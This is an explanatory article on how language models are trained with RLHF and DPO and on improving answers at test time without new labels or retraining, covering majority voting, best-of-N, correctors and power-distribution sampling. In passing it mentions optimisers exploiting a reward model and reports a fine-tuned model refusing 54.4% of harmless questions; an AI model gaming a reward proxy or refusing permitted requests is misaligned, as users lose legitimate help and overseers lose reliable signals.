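# Improving language model answers at test time without human labels or retraining, compared with RLHF and self-refinement training

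## How language models are trained and what RLHF adds

A large language model is a neural network that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. To improve its answers, developers usually train it further. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which relies on people's judgments about which of two answers is better. Developers can also use test-time refinement, which leaves the network unchanged and uses more computation on each question, for example by generating twenty answers and returning one of them.

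### Tokens, weights and context

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A typical vocabulary holds 50,000 to 100,000 tokens (Krishnamurthy, 2026, *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*). Given the text so far, the model computes one number for every token in the vocabulary, and a formula called the softmax turns those numbers into probabilities that sum to 1. A program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. It stops when it draws a special end marker or reaches a length limit.

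Since every token has a probability given the tokens before it, a whole answer has one too. If x is the prompt and y is an answer made of the tokens y₁ to yₙ, then

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Researchers call this distribution over answers the policy and write it as π. For a given prompt, the policy assigns a probability to every possible answer, and each run samples one answer according to those probabilities.

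Users can reshape the draw with a setting called the sampling temperature, τ. If zᵢ is the network's number for token i, the probability of drawing that token is

p(i) = exp(zᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / τ)

At temperature τ = 1, the program samples each token with the probability that the network learned in training. Lower temperatures shift probability towards the most likely tokens, and as τ approaches 0 the program always picks the most likely one. Very high temperatures make all tokens nearly equally likely. For example, if there are three tokens whose numbers are 2, 1 and 0, the first has a probability of 0.67 at τ = 1, 0.87 at τ = 0.5 and 0.51 at τ = 2. Methods that sample many answers need a temperature above 0, because otherwise every run would return practically the same text.

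These probabilities depend on the weights and on the context. The weights are numerical parameters that the network learns in training and that stay the same for every query afterwards. The context is the text the network has when it makes a prediction, which consists of the prompt, any added instructions or examples, and the part of the answer generated so far. The context changes with every query and can affect the answer a good deal. Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, cites a test of OpenAI's GPT-3 on trivia questions, where accuracy rose from 64.3% to 71.2% when researchers added worked examples to the prompt without changing the weights.

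### Pretraining and instruction tuning

Pretraining fits the weights to a very large collection of text, which Krishnamurthy puts at 1 to 20 trillion tokens. This stage needs no annotators, because the next token in each document serves as the correct answer. At every position, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the actual next token, and the training program adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6.

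The result is a base model, which continues text and does not reliably answer questions. In an example from Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a base model given "What is the capital of France?" may continue with the same question about Germany and Italy. Lambert also gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model named George W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida, an executive order and some facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has gone through the later stages of training, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped. Both models gave the right name, so the visible effect of the later training here was on the form of the answer.

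Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, does the first part of that work. Trainers collect prompts paired with good answers and continue training the model with the same next-token loss, counting only the answer's tokens so that the model learns to produce answers rather than predict questions. OpenAI tuned InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose recipe became standard, on about 13,000 prompts with answers written by hired labellers (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). Later recipes use many more examples (about a million for Tülu 3), most of them written by other models.

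A demonstration shows the model one acceptable answer but not how it compares with the alternatives. RLHF adds that comparison. It scores whole answers instead of single tokens and can push the model away from bad answers as well as towards good ones.

### From a comparison to a change in the weights

An instruction-tuned model, sampled twice on the prompt "Why is the sky blue?", might give two different answers. Answer A explains that air scatters blue light more strongly than red. Answer B attributes the colour to reflection from the sea. A labeller reads both and marks A as better. That mark is the human label, and it records one person's choice between two responses without the reason for it.

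For InstructGPT, about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers at a time on some 33,000 prompts. Ranking is efficient because nine ranked answers yield 36 pairs. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so a fair share of the labels would have been different with another labeller. The labels are also relative. Lambert points out that the chosen answer need not be correct, only better than the others. If the model had produced two wrong explanations of the sky, the labeller would still have picked one, and training would still have used that choice.

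Forty people cannot read every answer that a model generates during training, so the next step builds a stand-in for them. A reward model is a language model with a small extra layer that makes it return a single number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and an answer y. The Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons, connects those numbers to people's choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

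The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores predict an even split, and a lead of 2 predicts that A wins 88% of the time. Only the difference counts: adding 10 to every score would leave all the predictions as they were. Writing y⁺ for the preferred answer and y⁻ for the rejected one, the loss for one labelled pair is

loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

Suppose the reward model initially scores A at 0.2 and B at 0.5. It then gives the labeller's choice, A, a probability of 0.43, for a loss of 0.85. Training adjusts the reward model's weights to raise A's score relative to B's. If the scores move to 1.4 and −0.6, the probability rises to 0.88 and the loss drops to 0.13. Repeated over tens of thousands of prompts, these adjustments tune the reward model to whatever the labellers tended to favour, which can include things nobody asked them to reward, such as length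 and formatting.

In the last stage the language model generates answers to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifts the language model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more probable. The 31,000 prompts that InstructGPT used here carried no human labels at all. Training aims to

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the model in training, and π₀ is a frozen copy of it from before this stage. E[r(x, y)] is the average reward over prompts x from the training set and answers y that π generates. The second term is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

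KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y | x) · log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)), summed over all answers y

It is zero when the two models agree and grows as π drifts away. The number β controls how strongly training penalises this drift. Trainers include the penalty because the reward model is only a proxy for what people want, and an unconstrained optimiser will find answers that score well without being good.

To illustrate the tradeoff, suppose A and B are the only possible answers, with rewards of 1.4 and −0.6, and π₀ gives A a probability of 0.6.

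| Probability of A under π | Average reward | KL divergence | Objective at β = 1 | Objective at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.90 | 1.20 | 0.23 | 0.97 | 1.18 |
| 0.99 | 1.38 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 1.33 |

Moving from 0.90 to 0.99 lowers the objective at β = 1 but raises it at β = 0.1. The objective has an exact solution, which is useful in the later comparison with test-time methods.

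Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does not need a separate reward model. Its pairwise loss uses β · log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)), which measures the model's shift towards an answer, as that answer's reward. Training uses only the preference pairs and the frozen copy, so no new answers have to be generated and scored. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) proved in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that the two methods are not equivalent when the starting model favours the rejected answers too strongly. DPO's loss can then fall while the trained model still favours those answers.

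### Where the human label ends up

The labeller's choice of A over B is one of many comparisons used to train the reward model, and it changes that model's weights slightly. The reward model then scores answers that no person has read, to prompts the labeller may never have seen, and training uses those scores to adjust the language model's weights. When a user later asks why sunsets are red, the system ordinarily uses neither the label nor the reward model. The labeller's choice affects the response only through the language model's adjusted weights, which slightly change the probabilities of answers for every user and every prompt.

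Together, many such changes make a large difference. Ouyang and colleagues found that labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3, a base model of the same size, in 85% of comparisons. They also preferred a version of InstructGPT with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters to the full-sized GPT-3. A separate group of labellers, who had produced none of the training data, favoured InstructGPT at about the same rate. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the input, the rate of invented material was 21% for InstructGPT and 41% for GPT-3. InstructGPT scored lower on some public benchmarks, but the team reduced this loss by mixing pretraining text into the last stage of training.

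The 85% figure overstates RLHF's effect because it compares a model trained with the whole pipeline, including instruction tuning, to a base model given a bare prompt. When the team put a few well-chosen examples before GPT-3's prompt, InstructGPT's win rate fell to 71%, so changing the context alone recovered part of the gain from training. This fits what Lambert calls the elicitation theory, that later training mostly draws out abilities the base model already has. He expects the theory to hold for light training but not for the newest models, whose developers use far more computation for reinforcement learning.

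RLHF is now one stage among several. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, gives the usual order as pretraining, instruction tuning, preference tuning and then reinforcement learning in which a program checks the result, for instance by comparing a final number with the known answer or running tests on code. Preference pairs don't always contain a human label. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), the developers of the open model OLMo 3 created 125,000 of its training pairs without human comparison, by taking the preferred answer from a strong model and the rejected one from a weak model.

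Accounts differ on whether ordinary users' clicks are used to train language models. Krishnamurthy writes that companies use them only for product testing and analytics, and that training relies on paid annotators. Lambert, who has built such training pipelines, says it depends on the application. Lambert's claim is safer because the large developers publish so little about their preference data.

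All of these methods store the improvement in the weights. The alternative is to leave the weights unchanged and use more computation on each query. Li, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Preference Optimization*, describe training as a search for better parameters and the test-time approach as a search for a better context. Their method samples several answers to a query, scores them, and has the model explain why the best one is better than the worst. The model then generates new answers with that critique in its context, and the cycle repeats. This avoids retraining but still needs an outside preference signal, because the scores come from a reward model that stands in for human preferences. Without the reward model, a method would have only the fixed model, the query, whatever unlabelled text someone can put in the context, and more computation.

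## What "without labels" and "without retraining" mean

Researchers describe many methods as label-free, unsupervised, training-free or test-time. These terms have no fixed meanings, and one can apply to a method when the others don't. Two properties distinguish the methods more reliably: where the signal that one answer is better than another comes from, and where the improvement is stored. "Without labels" refers to the first property and "without retraining" to the second.

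### The signal and the store

Suppose a model answers "What is 17 × 24?" twenty times, and twelve of the answers are 408. A program could choose 408 because the model gives it the highest probability, or because it is the most frequent answer. It could also ask the model to look for mistakes in one of its answers. These signals all come from the model itself. A calculator provides an outside signal without anyone having to judge the answer. A reward model is also an outside signal, but it depends on people because developers fit it to human preferences.

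*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) surveys methods in which a model revises its own answers and classifies them by the source of feedback: the model itself, a model fine-tuned to give feedback, or external information. External information includes code executors, search engines, and the correct answers to the test questions. A method can appear label-free and still use these correct answers. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) notes that two well-known prompting methods, RCI and Reflexion, used them to guide revision. If the model revises only the answers that the answer key marks as wrong, the score cannot fall, because right answers are left unchanged. Without the key, the same techniques lowered performance on reasoning tasks. The paper calls revision without external or human feedback "intrinsic self-correction."

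Where an improvement is stored determines how long it lasts. When a vote selects an answer, nothing is stored, and the next query starts from scratch. An improvement stored in the prompt can last longer. In *Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025), the weights stay frozen while the model compares its own attempts at a problem and writes notes on what led to high rewards. The method adds these notes to the prompt for later queries. An improvement can also be stored in a helper model, a second network that corrects or steers the main one, such as the one Ji, Chen and colleagues trained in *Aligner* (2024). Finally, it can be stored in the main model's weights, where a change can affect every later answer. Test-time reinforcement learning, which Zuo, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *TTRL* (2025), changes the weights using the model's own majority votes.

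The same signal can be used with or without retraining. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) had a model label a set of examples so that the labels predicted one another as well as possible, a method called internal coherence maximization (ICM). They then either put the labelled examples into the prompt or trained the model on them.

In the table, "new human labels" means labels that a method needs beyond those that went into the starting model.

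| Method | Signal | Store | New human labels? | Main model's weights change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | Agreement among samples | Answer | No | No |
| Critique and revision | The model's own critique | Answer | No | No |
| Running generated code against tests | A program | Answer | Only if people write the tests | No |
| ICM with labels in the prompt | The model's own probabilities | Prompt | No | No |
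| Training-Free GRPO | Rewards for earlier attempts | Prompt | Depends on the reward | No |
| Best-of-N with a reward model | Reward model | Answer | Yes | No |
| Test-time preference optimization | Reward model | Answer | Yes | No |
| Aligner | Corrections by people and models | Helper model | Yes | No |
| Test-time reinforcement learning | Agreement among samples | Weights | No | Yes |
| ICM with fine-tuning | The model's own probabilities | Weights | No | Yes |
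| Training on self-revised answers | The model's own critique | Weights | No | Yes |
| RLHF | Reward model | Weights | Yes | Yes |

### How surveys classify the methods

Surveys usually classify these methods differently. *A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2025) sorts them by when they act. Pre-decoding methods change the prompt, in-decoding methods alter token probabilities or the network's internal activations during generation, and post-decoding methods filter or rewrite the finished answer. This classification is useful to engineers because those who use a model only through a commercial interface often cannot access its internals.

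Pan and colleagues write that training-free methods often need no labelled datasets. That is true of many of them, but the survey groups methods by timing, which is a poor guide to whether a method needs labels. The in-decoding group contains RAIN, in which the model evaluates its own partial answers, and ARGS, which uses token-level rewards to guide the choice of words. The post-decoding group contains methods in which a model examines its own output, and Aligner, which needed preference data and a training run.

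The term "inference-time alignment" is no clearer about whether human labels are used. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) describes it as selecting or steering responses according to a reward signal without updating the model. It then studies what a learner can achieve when its only information about the reward is preference data from humans or AI. *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025) lists human feedback, feedback from the task or a verifier, and pretrained reward models as possible sources of reward.

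"Test-time scaling" can include methods that change a model's weights. *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) counts supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning among its techniques, because training can teach a model to reason for longer when it answers. Zuo and colleagues divide test-time scaling into test-time training, which updates weights, and test-time inference, which does not. Test-time refinement corresponds to test-time inference. But Li and colleagues use "test-time training" for the loop in test-time preference optimization, which changes no weights.

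### Methods that meet only one condition

Test-time preference optimization avoids retraining, but its signal comes from a reward model. For comparison, Li and colleagues also used the same signal to retrain the model. They sampled five answers per query from the same starting model, had the same reward model pick the best and the worst, and trained on those pairs with DPO, which puts the reward model's preferences into the weights.

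The test-time version still depends on human preferences, even though its users can download a ready-made reward model and annotate nothing themselves. The reward model is separate from the main model, and the preferences other people supplied for it determine which answer counts as better. If users want a standard that the reward model doesn't capture, someone has to supply new data or a different reward.

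Test-time reinforcement learning uses no human labels, but it does retrain the model. The training signal is a vote among the model's own answers, and every round of training changes the weights. The vote can be wrong. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) splits its error into two parts. One is chance variation from drawing a limited number of samples, which more sampling reduces. The other arises when the answer the model would give most often in the long run is itself wrong, and this part is generally impossible to identify without external supervision. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how training then rewards a popular wrong answer and increases its share of the vote over the rounds. The paper uses a tool to check the answers, which changes the signal but still requires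 no human labels and still stores the improvement in the weights.

Aligner is the hardest case, because the main model stays fixed while another model goes through training. Ji and colleagues collected 27,000 queries and had several open models answer them. GPT-4, Llama2-70B-Chat and human annotators then revised the answers according to principles of helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. This gave triples of a query x, an original answer a and a correction c. The corrector, μ, learns to produce c from the other two by minimising

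loss = −log μ(c | a, x)

A warm-up stage comes first, in which the "correction" is identical to the original answer. The corrector thus learns to copy before it learns to change anything, which helps it leave good answers mostly alone. Once it is in place, the probability that a user sees the answer c is

π′(c | x) = Σ μ(c | a, x) · π(a | x), summed over all original answers a

This formula leaves the main model's distribution, π, unchanged. All of the improvement comes from the corrector, μ, so one corrector can work with many models, including models whose weights the corrector's owner cannot access.

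Ji and colleagues used a corrector with 7 billion parameters to revise the answers of 11 models. On two sets of safety-related questions, it raised helpfulness by an average of 21.9% and harmlessness by an average of 23.8%. The abstract gives a figure of 68.9% for helpfulness, which matches the average for two other datasets, one on empathy and one on reasoning about dialogues. Some models got worse on some measures. For example, the corrector reduced the helpfulness of Llama2-70B-Chat, which had already been trained with RLHF, by 6.6% on one of the safety sets.

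The team also compared the corrector with two ways of prompting a model to revise its own answers, neither of which needs extra data. The table gives the better of the two results in each case.

| Main model | Measure | Best prompting result | Aligner-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Helpfulness | +26.6% | +17.5% |
| GPT-4 | Harmlessness | +15.3% | +26.9% |
| Alpaca2-7B | Helpfulness | +30.1% | +36.6% |
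| Alpaca2-7B | Harmlessness | +24.1% | +58.9% |

The preference data seems to have helped most when the main model was weak or when the task was to decide what counts as harmful. Prompting GPT-4 to improve its own answers made them more helpful than using the corrector did.

*SDA* (2025), which presents a rival method, lists Aligner under inference-time alignment but objects that it needs additional training on preference data, which is not always feasible. Both descriptions are accurate, because Aligner avoids retraining the main model but still requires training and labels. The same is true of the method in *Reward-Shifted Speculative Sampling Is An Efficient Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Aligner* (2025), which drops the reward model during generation and uses a small draft model that reflects human preferences to guide a large frozen one.

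A corrector's output can also serve as training data for the main model later. Ji and colleagues treated corrected answers as preferred and the originals as rejected, then used the pairs for further rounds of RLHF and DPO, which trained the helper model's improvements into the main model's weights.

### Two ambiguous terms

"Self-refinement" can mean a prompting loop or a training method. In the prompting loop, a model criticises and rewrites its answer before returning it to the user, and its weights stay fixed. The training method uses the revisions to update the weights.

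*Refine-n-Judge* (Cayir, Tao and colleagues, 2025) shows how close test-time refinement and self-refinement training can be. One model gives feedback on an answer, rewrites it and judges whether the new version is better. The loop stops when the model does not judge the new version better, or after ten rounds. If a program returned the answer at that point, the method would be critique and revision. *Refine-n-Judge* instead uses the final answers to fine-tune Llama models. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, the 8-billion-parameter model beat the same model trained on the original answers 70% of the time, and the 70-billion-parameter model did so 75% of the time. The loop needed no additional human annotation or separate reward model, but these gains came from retraining.

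Some training also aims to make a model better at the loop. *Evolving LLMs' Self-Refinement Capability via Synergistic Training-Inference Optimization* (2025) observes that current open models have difficulty improving their own responses. It applies supervised fine-tuning and then preference training, after which the model revises its answers at test time. Any improvement from revision then depends on the training as well as the loop. A fair test of the loop alone would compare the trained model with and without revision.

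"Unsupervised data" is similarly ambiguous. It can refer to unlabelled inputs, such as questions without answers, or to text that the model itself generated. Test-time reinforcement learning uses both. Zuo and colleagues took benchmark questions without their answers and had the model generate 64 responses to each for a majority vote. Majority voting on one user's question needs no other inputs.

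Unlabelled inputs come from outside the model and can carry information that it lacks, whereas a model's own samples come only from its weights, its context and random numbers. In some of the experiments by Wen and colleagues, each input was a pair of texts to compare. In others, it was a question with a proposed answer, and the missing label was whether the answer was correct. For TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, the proposed answers were the benchmark's own answer choices, so the model received a ready-made collection of right and wrong claims to sort, without being told which were right.

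### Human labels already inside the model

An instruction-tuned model has usually been trained on many human labels before anyone applies a test-time method. Wen and colleagues note that Meta trained its Llama 2 chat models on nearly 30,000 human demonstrations and 3 million human preference judgments. When such a model criticises its own answer, the standard it applies comes partly from those judgments. One might therefore object that no method that uses the model is label-free.

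However, "without labels" means without additional labels. Suppose majority voting raises a chat model's accuracy from 50% to 60%. The model was trained on the same 3 million judgments in both cases, so the ten-point gain required no new ones. This distinction matters to a developer deciding whether to hire annotators.

This reply correctly identifies when the labels were used, but the test-time method may still depend on them. It may work only because earlier labels taught the model, for instance, to follow an instruction such as "find the mistakes in this answer". The experiments in the survey by Pan and colleagues can't rule this out, because all of them used Llama-2-7b-chat, which Meta had already trained to refuse harmful requests. The unmodified model resisted 37.6% of a set of adversarial prompts. Steering the network's activations, without changing its weights, raised this to 97.8%,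 slightly above the 94.6% of a fine-tuned comparison model. The steered model also refused only 0.8% of harmless questions, compared with 54.4% for the fine-tuned one. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that models might need prior fine-tuning before training-free methods work on them.

Only an experiment on a base model can show that a method works without earlier demonstrations or preference labels. Wen and colleagues ran one with Llama 3.1 models that had no instruction tuning, RLHF or other post-training. Without examples in the prompt, these models often judged answers no better than chance. After fine-tuning on labels they had generated themselves through ICM, they judged mathematical solutions with 77.0% accuracy, compared with 78.1% after fine-tuning on gold labels. On TruthfulQA, the figures were 90.9% and 92.0%.

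The team also fine-tuned the same base models on labels from GPT-4o, which has had extensive training on human feedback. These models scored 75.1% on the mathematical task and only 81.9% on TruthfulQA. Training the labelling model on human feedback was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a good result. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that training, because GPT-4o labelled each example separately, while ICM chose labels that fitted together across the whole set.

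A more radical version of the objection applies even to base models. People wrote most of the pretraining text, which includes corrected homework, product reviews and arguments about who is right. In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue that this text supplies the supervised signal, so the search for coherent labels is unsupervised but the pipeline as a whole, including pretraining, is semi-supervised. This applies to every experiment with a language model trained on human text. The text may also contain the benchmark's answers. Wen and colleagues could not inspect Llama's training data to rule that out, though they also got good results with Claude 4 Sonnet on assistant-training data that was not in its pretraining text.

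"Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models" also tests ICM on a task designed to make it fail. The correct answers reflect a personal preference for poems that mention the sun, but the base model is asked only which of two poems is better. ICM did no better than random guessing, because the model's concept of a good poem had nothing to do with the sun. An explicit instruction to prefer poems about the sun would presumably have solved the problem, and it would have counted as human input but not as a human label.

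## Sampling several answers and choosing one

The simplest way to avoid both new labels and retraining is to have the model answer the same query several times and return one of the answers. Zhang and colleagues write that the result depends on coverage, the chance that at least one sample is correct, and on how well the program picks among the samples. Coverage grows quickly with the number of samples. If each sample has a 40% chance of being correct, five independent samples include a correct one 92% of the time. Picking out a correct answer is harder because the program has no labels to check the samples against.

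### Majority voting

Majority voting, also called self-consistency, returns the most frequent final answer. Suppose a question has only two possible answers and each sample is right with probability p. A vote among five independent samples is right when at least three of them are:

P(vote is right) = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

At p = 0.6 the three terms are 0.346, 0.259 and 0.078, so voting raises accuracy from 60% to about 68%. At p = 0.4 it lowers accuracy from 40% to about 32%. More samples strengthen both effects because they make the vote more likely to pick the answer the model gives most often, whether or not it is correct. With 25 samples, 60% becomes 85% and 40% becomes 15%.

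The dividing line is 50% only when there are two possible answers. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and each of ten wrong answers 7% of the time, the right answer wins nearly every large vote. But if 40% of the samples give the same wrong answer, 30% is not enough for the right answer to win reliably, however many samples the program draws.

The calculation also assumes that the samples are independent. Samples for a single question are, since each run uses fresh random numbers. But a benchmark's average accuracy can't go into the formula, because all the samples for a question share whatever makes that question easy or hard. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time on half of the questions and 40% of the time on the other half, for an average of 60%. Majority voting over five samples raises accuracy on the first half to 94% and lowers it on the second to 32%. The new average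 is 63%, whereas applying the formula to the 60% average would give 68%. Voting has no effect if the model always gives the same answer to a given question.

Finally, voting requires answers that can be compared. A program can extract the number or letter at the end of each solution and count matches, if it treats "408" and "four hundred and eight" as the same. Two essays or emails almost never match, so counting matches can't identify the best one.

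On suitable tasks, the gains from voting can be large. In *Scalable Power Sampling*, Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026) took 16 samples per question on MATH500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small base model specialised in mathematics, scored 49.6% with one sample at temperature 1 and 69.0% with one sample at temperature 0.25. Voting raised this to 78.9%. The same model scored 78.5% after training with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that here rewarded answers matching a training set's answer key. A version of DeepSeek-Math-7B already trained with GRPO scored 49.2% on MATH500 with or without voting. Ji, Tutunov and colleagues suggest that training had already made its answers less varied.

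### Choosing the most probable or most confident answer

Best-of-N scores each answer and picks the highest-scoring one instead of taking a vote. The score can come from a reward model, which would bring in human preferences, or from the model's own probability for the whole answer, which needs no labels. This probability is usually expressed as a logarithm, which turns the product of the token probabilities into a sum. The method works on essays as well as numbers because no two answers have to match. But every term in the sum is zero or negative, so each extra token tends to lower the total. A 100-token answer with a typical token probability of 0.95 scores −5.1, while a 300-token answer with a typical probability of 0.98 scores −6.1. The shorter answer is chosen even though the model gave the tokens in the longer one higher probabilities. Dividing each total by the number of tokens puts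 the longer answer first. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, found that this average beat the total by 4.6 percentage points on MATH500 with the base model Qwen2.5-7B. It made less difference with two instruction-tuned models.

*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) defines a related score, confidence, as the negative entropy of the next-token probabilities, averaged over the answer. Confidence is high when one token has nearly all the probability at each step, and it falls as the probability is spread more evenly across tokens. Unlike likelihood, which uses only the probabilities of the sampled tokens, confidence also uses those of the alternatives.

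Both scores contain some information about correctness. In *Sample Where You Struggle*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) pooled answers from three benchmarks and found that wrong answers tended to have higher total entropy than right ones. However, pooling can overstate how useful a score is for best-of-N, which only compares answers to the same question. For example, if the answers to an easy question are all probable and nearly all right, and the answers to a hard one are all improbable and nearly all wrong, probability predicts correctness almost perfectly across the two questions. But it may not distinguish right answers from wrong ones within either question.

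*When are likely answers right?* (Zenn and Geiping, 2026) tested on six benchmarks whether more probable answers are more often correct, both across questions and among answers to the same question. Across the questions in a benchmark, more probable answers were usually correct more often, especially in mathematics. To compare answers to the same question, Zenn and Geiping drew 32 answers to each question at temperature 0.25 and correlated probability with correctness. These correlations were spread evenly around zero, and their average was positive only on MATH500. They were higher for questions where more of the samples were right, which are the questions where choosing well matters least. Weighting each vote by its answer's probability often did worse than a plain majority vote.

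The results for best-of-N are mixed. Ji, Tutunov and colleagues picked the most probable of 32 answers. On MATH500, this scored 5.4 points higher than a single low-temperature sample with DeepSeek-Math-7B and 2.2 points higher with Qwen2.5-7B, but 0.6 points lower with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. All three models did better with a majority vote among 16 answers. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, best-of-32 scored below the single low-temperature sample with all three models.

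### The power distribution

As N grows, best-of-N by likelihood approaches the single most probable answer. The power distribution is a gentler way to favour probable answers. It raises the probability of each whole answer to a power α above 1 and rescales the results so that they sum to 1:

π_α(y | x) = π(y | x)^α / Σ π(y′ | x)^α, summed over all answers y′

If one answer is twice as probable as another under the original model, it is 16 times as probable at α = 4. This shift towards answers that were already more probable is called sharpening.

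Lowering the temperature to 1/α looks like the same operation, since it raises each token's probability to the power α. The difference is in the rescaling. As a short proof in *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows, tempering each token gives a whole answer the probability

π(y | x)^α / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ)

where Zₜ is the sum of the powered probabilities of all possible tokens at step t. These sums depend on the tokens chosen so far, so different answers are divided by different amounts. The power distribution divides every answer by the same constant.

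For example, suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. A leads to six equally likely answers, and B leads to only one.

| | Original model | Each token tempered (τ = 1/4) | Whole answers tempered (α = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the six answers after A | 10% | 13.9% | 0.4% |
| All answers after A | 60% | 83.5% | 2.3% |
| The one answer after B | 40% | 16.5% | 97.7% |

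Tempering each token separately compares only 0.6⁴ for A with 0.4⁴ for B at the first step, so A is chosen about 84% of the time. Tempering whole answers gives the six answers that begin with A a weight of 0.1⁴ each and the one that begins with B a weight of 0.4⁴, so B is chosen about 98% of the time. The power distribution thus accounts for what follows a token, and it penalises openings that leave the probability spread over many continuations.

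Sampling from the power distribution can help with reasoning. Ji, Tutunov and colleagues give a toy model that answers "2 + 2" either by guessing (probability 0.6, right 55% of the time) or by planning and calculating (probability 0.4, right 95% of the time). The model is right 71% of the time. Lowering the temperature to 0.25 makes it guess more often, and its accuracy works out at about 74%. The power distribution at α = 4 gives about 86%, because the correct planned answer is the most probable complete response.

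That outcome depends on how the toy model is built. In the example with A and B, the six answers after A could be correct derivations of the same number, and the answer after B could be a memorised mistake. Majority voting counts answers that reach the same conclusion together, so with enough samples it would return the right number. The power distribution would return the mistake almost every time, because it treats the six derivations as separate texts and favours individual texts with high probability.

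### Sampling from the power distribution

Nobody can compute the power distribution directly, because the sum in its denominator runs over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ texts of 100 tokens. Karan and Du avoided the sum with the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, a standard method from statistics that needs only the ratio of two answers' probabilities. Their sampler works as follows:

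1. Generate a block of 192 tokens at temperature 1/α, with α = 4.
2. Pick a random position in the text so far and regenerate everything from there to the end of the block.
3. Replace the old text y with the new text y′ with probability min(1, R), where R = [π(y′ | x)^α · q(y | y′)] / [π(y | x)^α · q(y′ | y)].
4. After ten such attempts, add the next block and repeat, up to 3,072 tokens.

Here q(y′ | y) is the probability of proposing y′ when the current text is y. Including it corrects for proposals already favouring some texts. In the example above, suppose the current text is one of the answers after A, and the sampler proposes replacements by running the unmodified model from the start. For a move to the answer after B, R = (0.4⁴ × 0.1) / (0.1⁴ × 0.4) = 64, so the sampler always accepts it. For the reverse move, R is 1/64, so the sampler accepts it less than 2% of the time. With enough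 attempts, the texts the sampler visits follow the power distribution.

Regenerating the text so many times is slow, and several groups published faster samplers in 2026. Ji, Tutunov and colleagues proved that the power distribution's next-token probabilities are the low-temperature ones multiplied by a correction for each token:

ζ(v) = Σ π(c | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, v)^α, summed over all continuations c after token v

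The correction is 1/216 for A and 1 for B, so B overtakes A. The sampler estimates the correction by generating eight short continuations for each of eight candidates.

Power-SMC, a sampler based on sequential Monte Carlo, develops many partial answers at once. It gives each one a weight and periodically discards those with low weights and duplicates those with high ones. The weights depend on how concentrated the next-token probabilities were, so it keeps partial answers for which the model was confident at every step. *The Model Knows, the Decoder Finds* (Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) introduces APPS, a sampler that adds short trial continuations (rollouts) to this selection. A variant that needs less compute replaces the rollouts with a trained helper model, a small network that predicts their results.

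Guo and colleagues keep Metropolis-Hastings but focus the rewriting on high-entropy passages. They skip blocks where the model was nearly certain of every token and leave a term out of the acceptance rule, so their sampler only approximates the original.

The table gives accuracies in per cent. The figures for Power-SMC are those that Guo and colleagues list.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA | Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA |
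|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sample, temperature 1 | 49.6 | 27.8 | 49.8 | 27.8 |
| One sample, temperature 0.25 | 69.0 | 35.3 | 62.8 | 30.3 |
| Most probable of 32 | 68.4 | 34.3 | 65.0 | 28.2 |
| Majority vote among 16 | 78.9 | 38.4 | 67.0 | 28.2 |
| Metropolis-Hastings | 74.8 | 38.9 | 70.6 | 31.8 |
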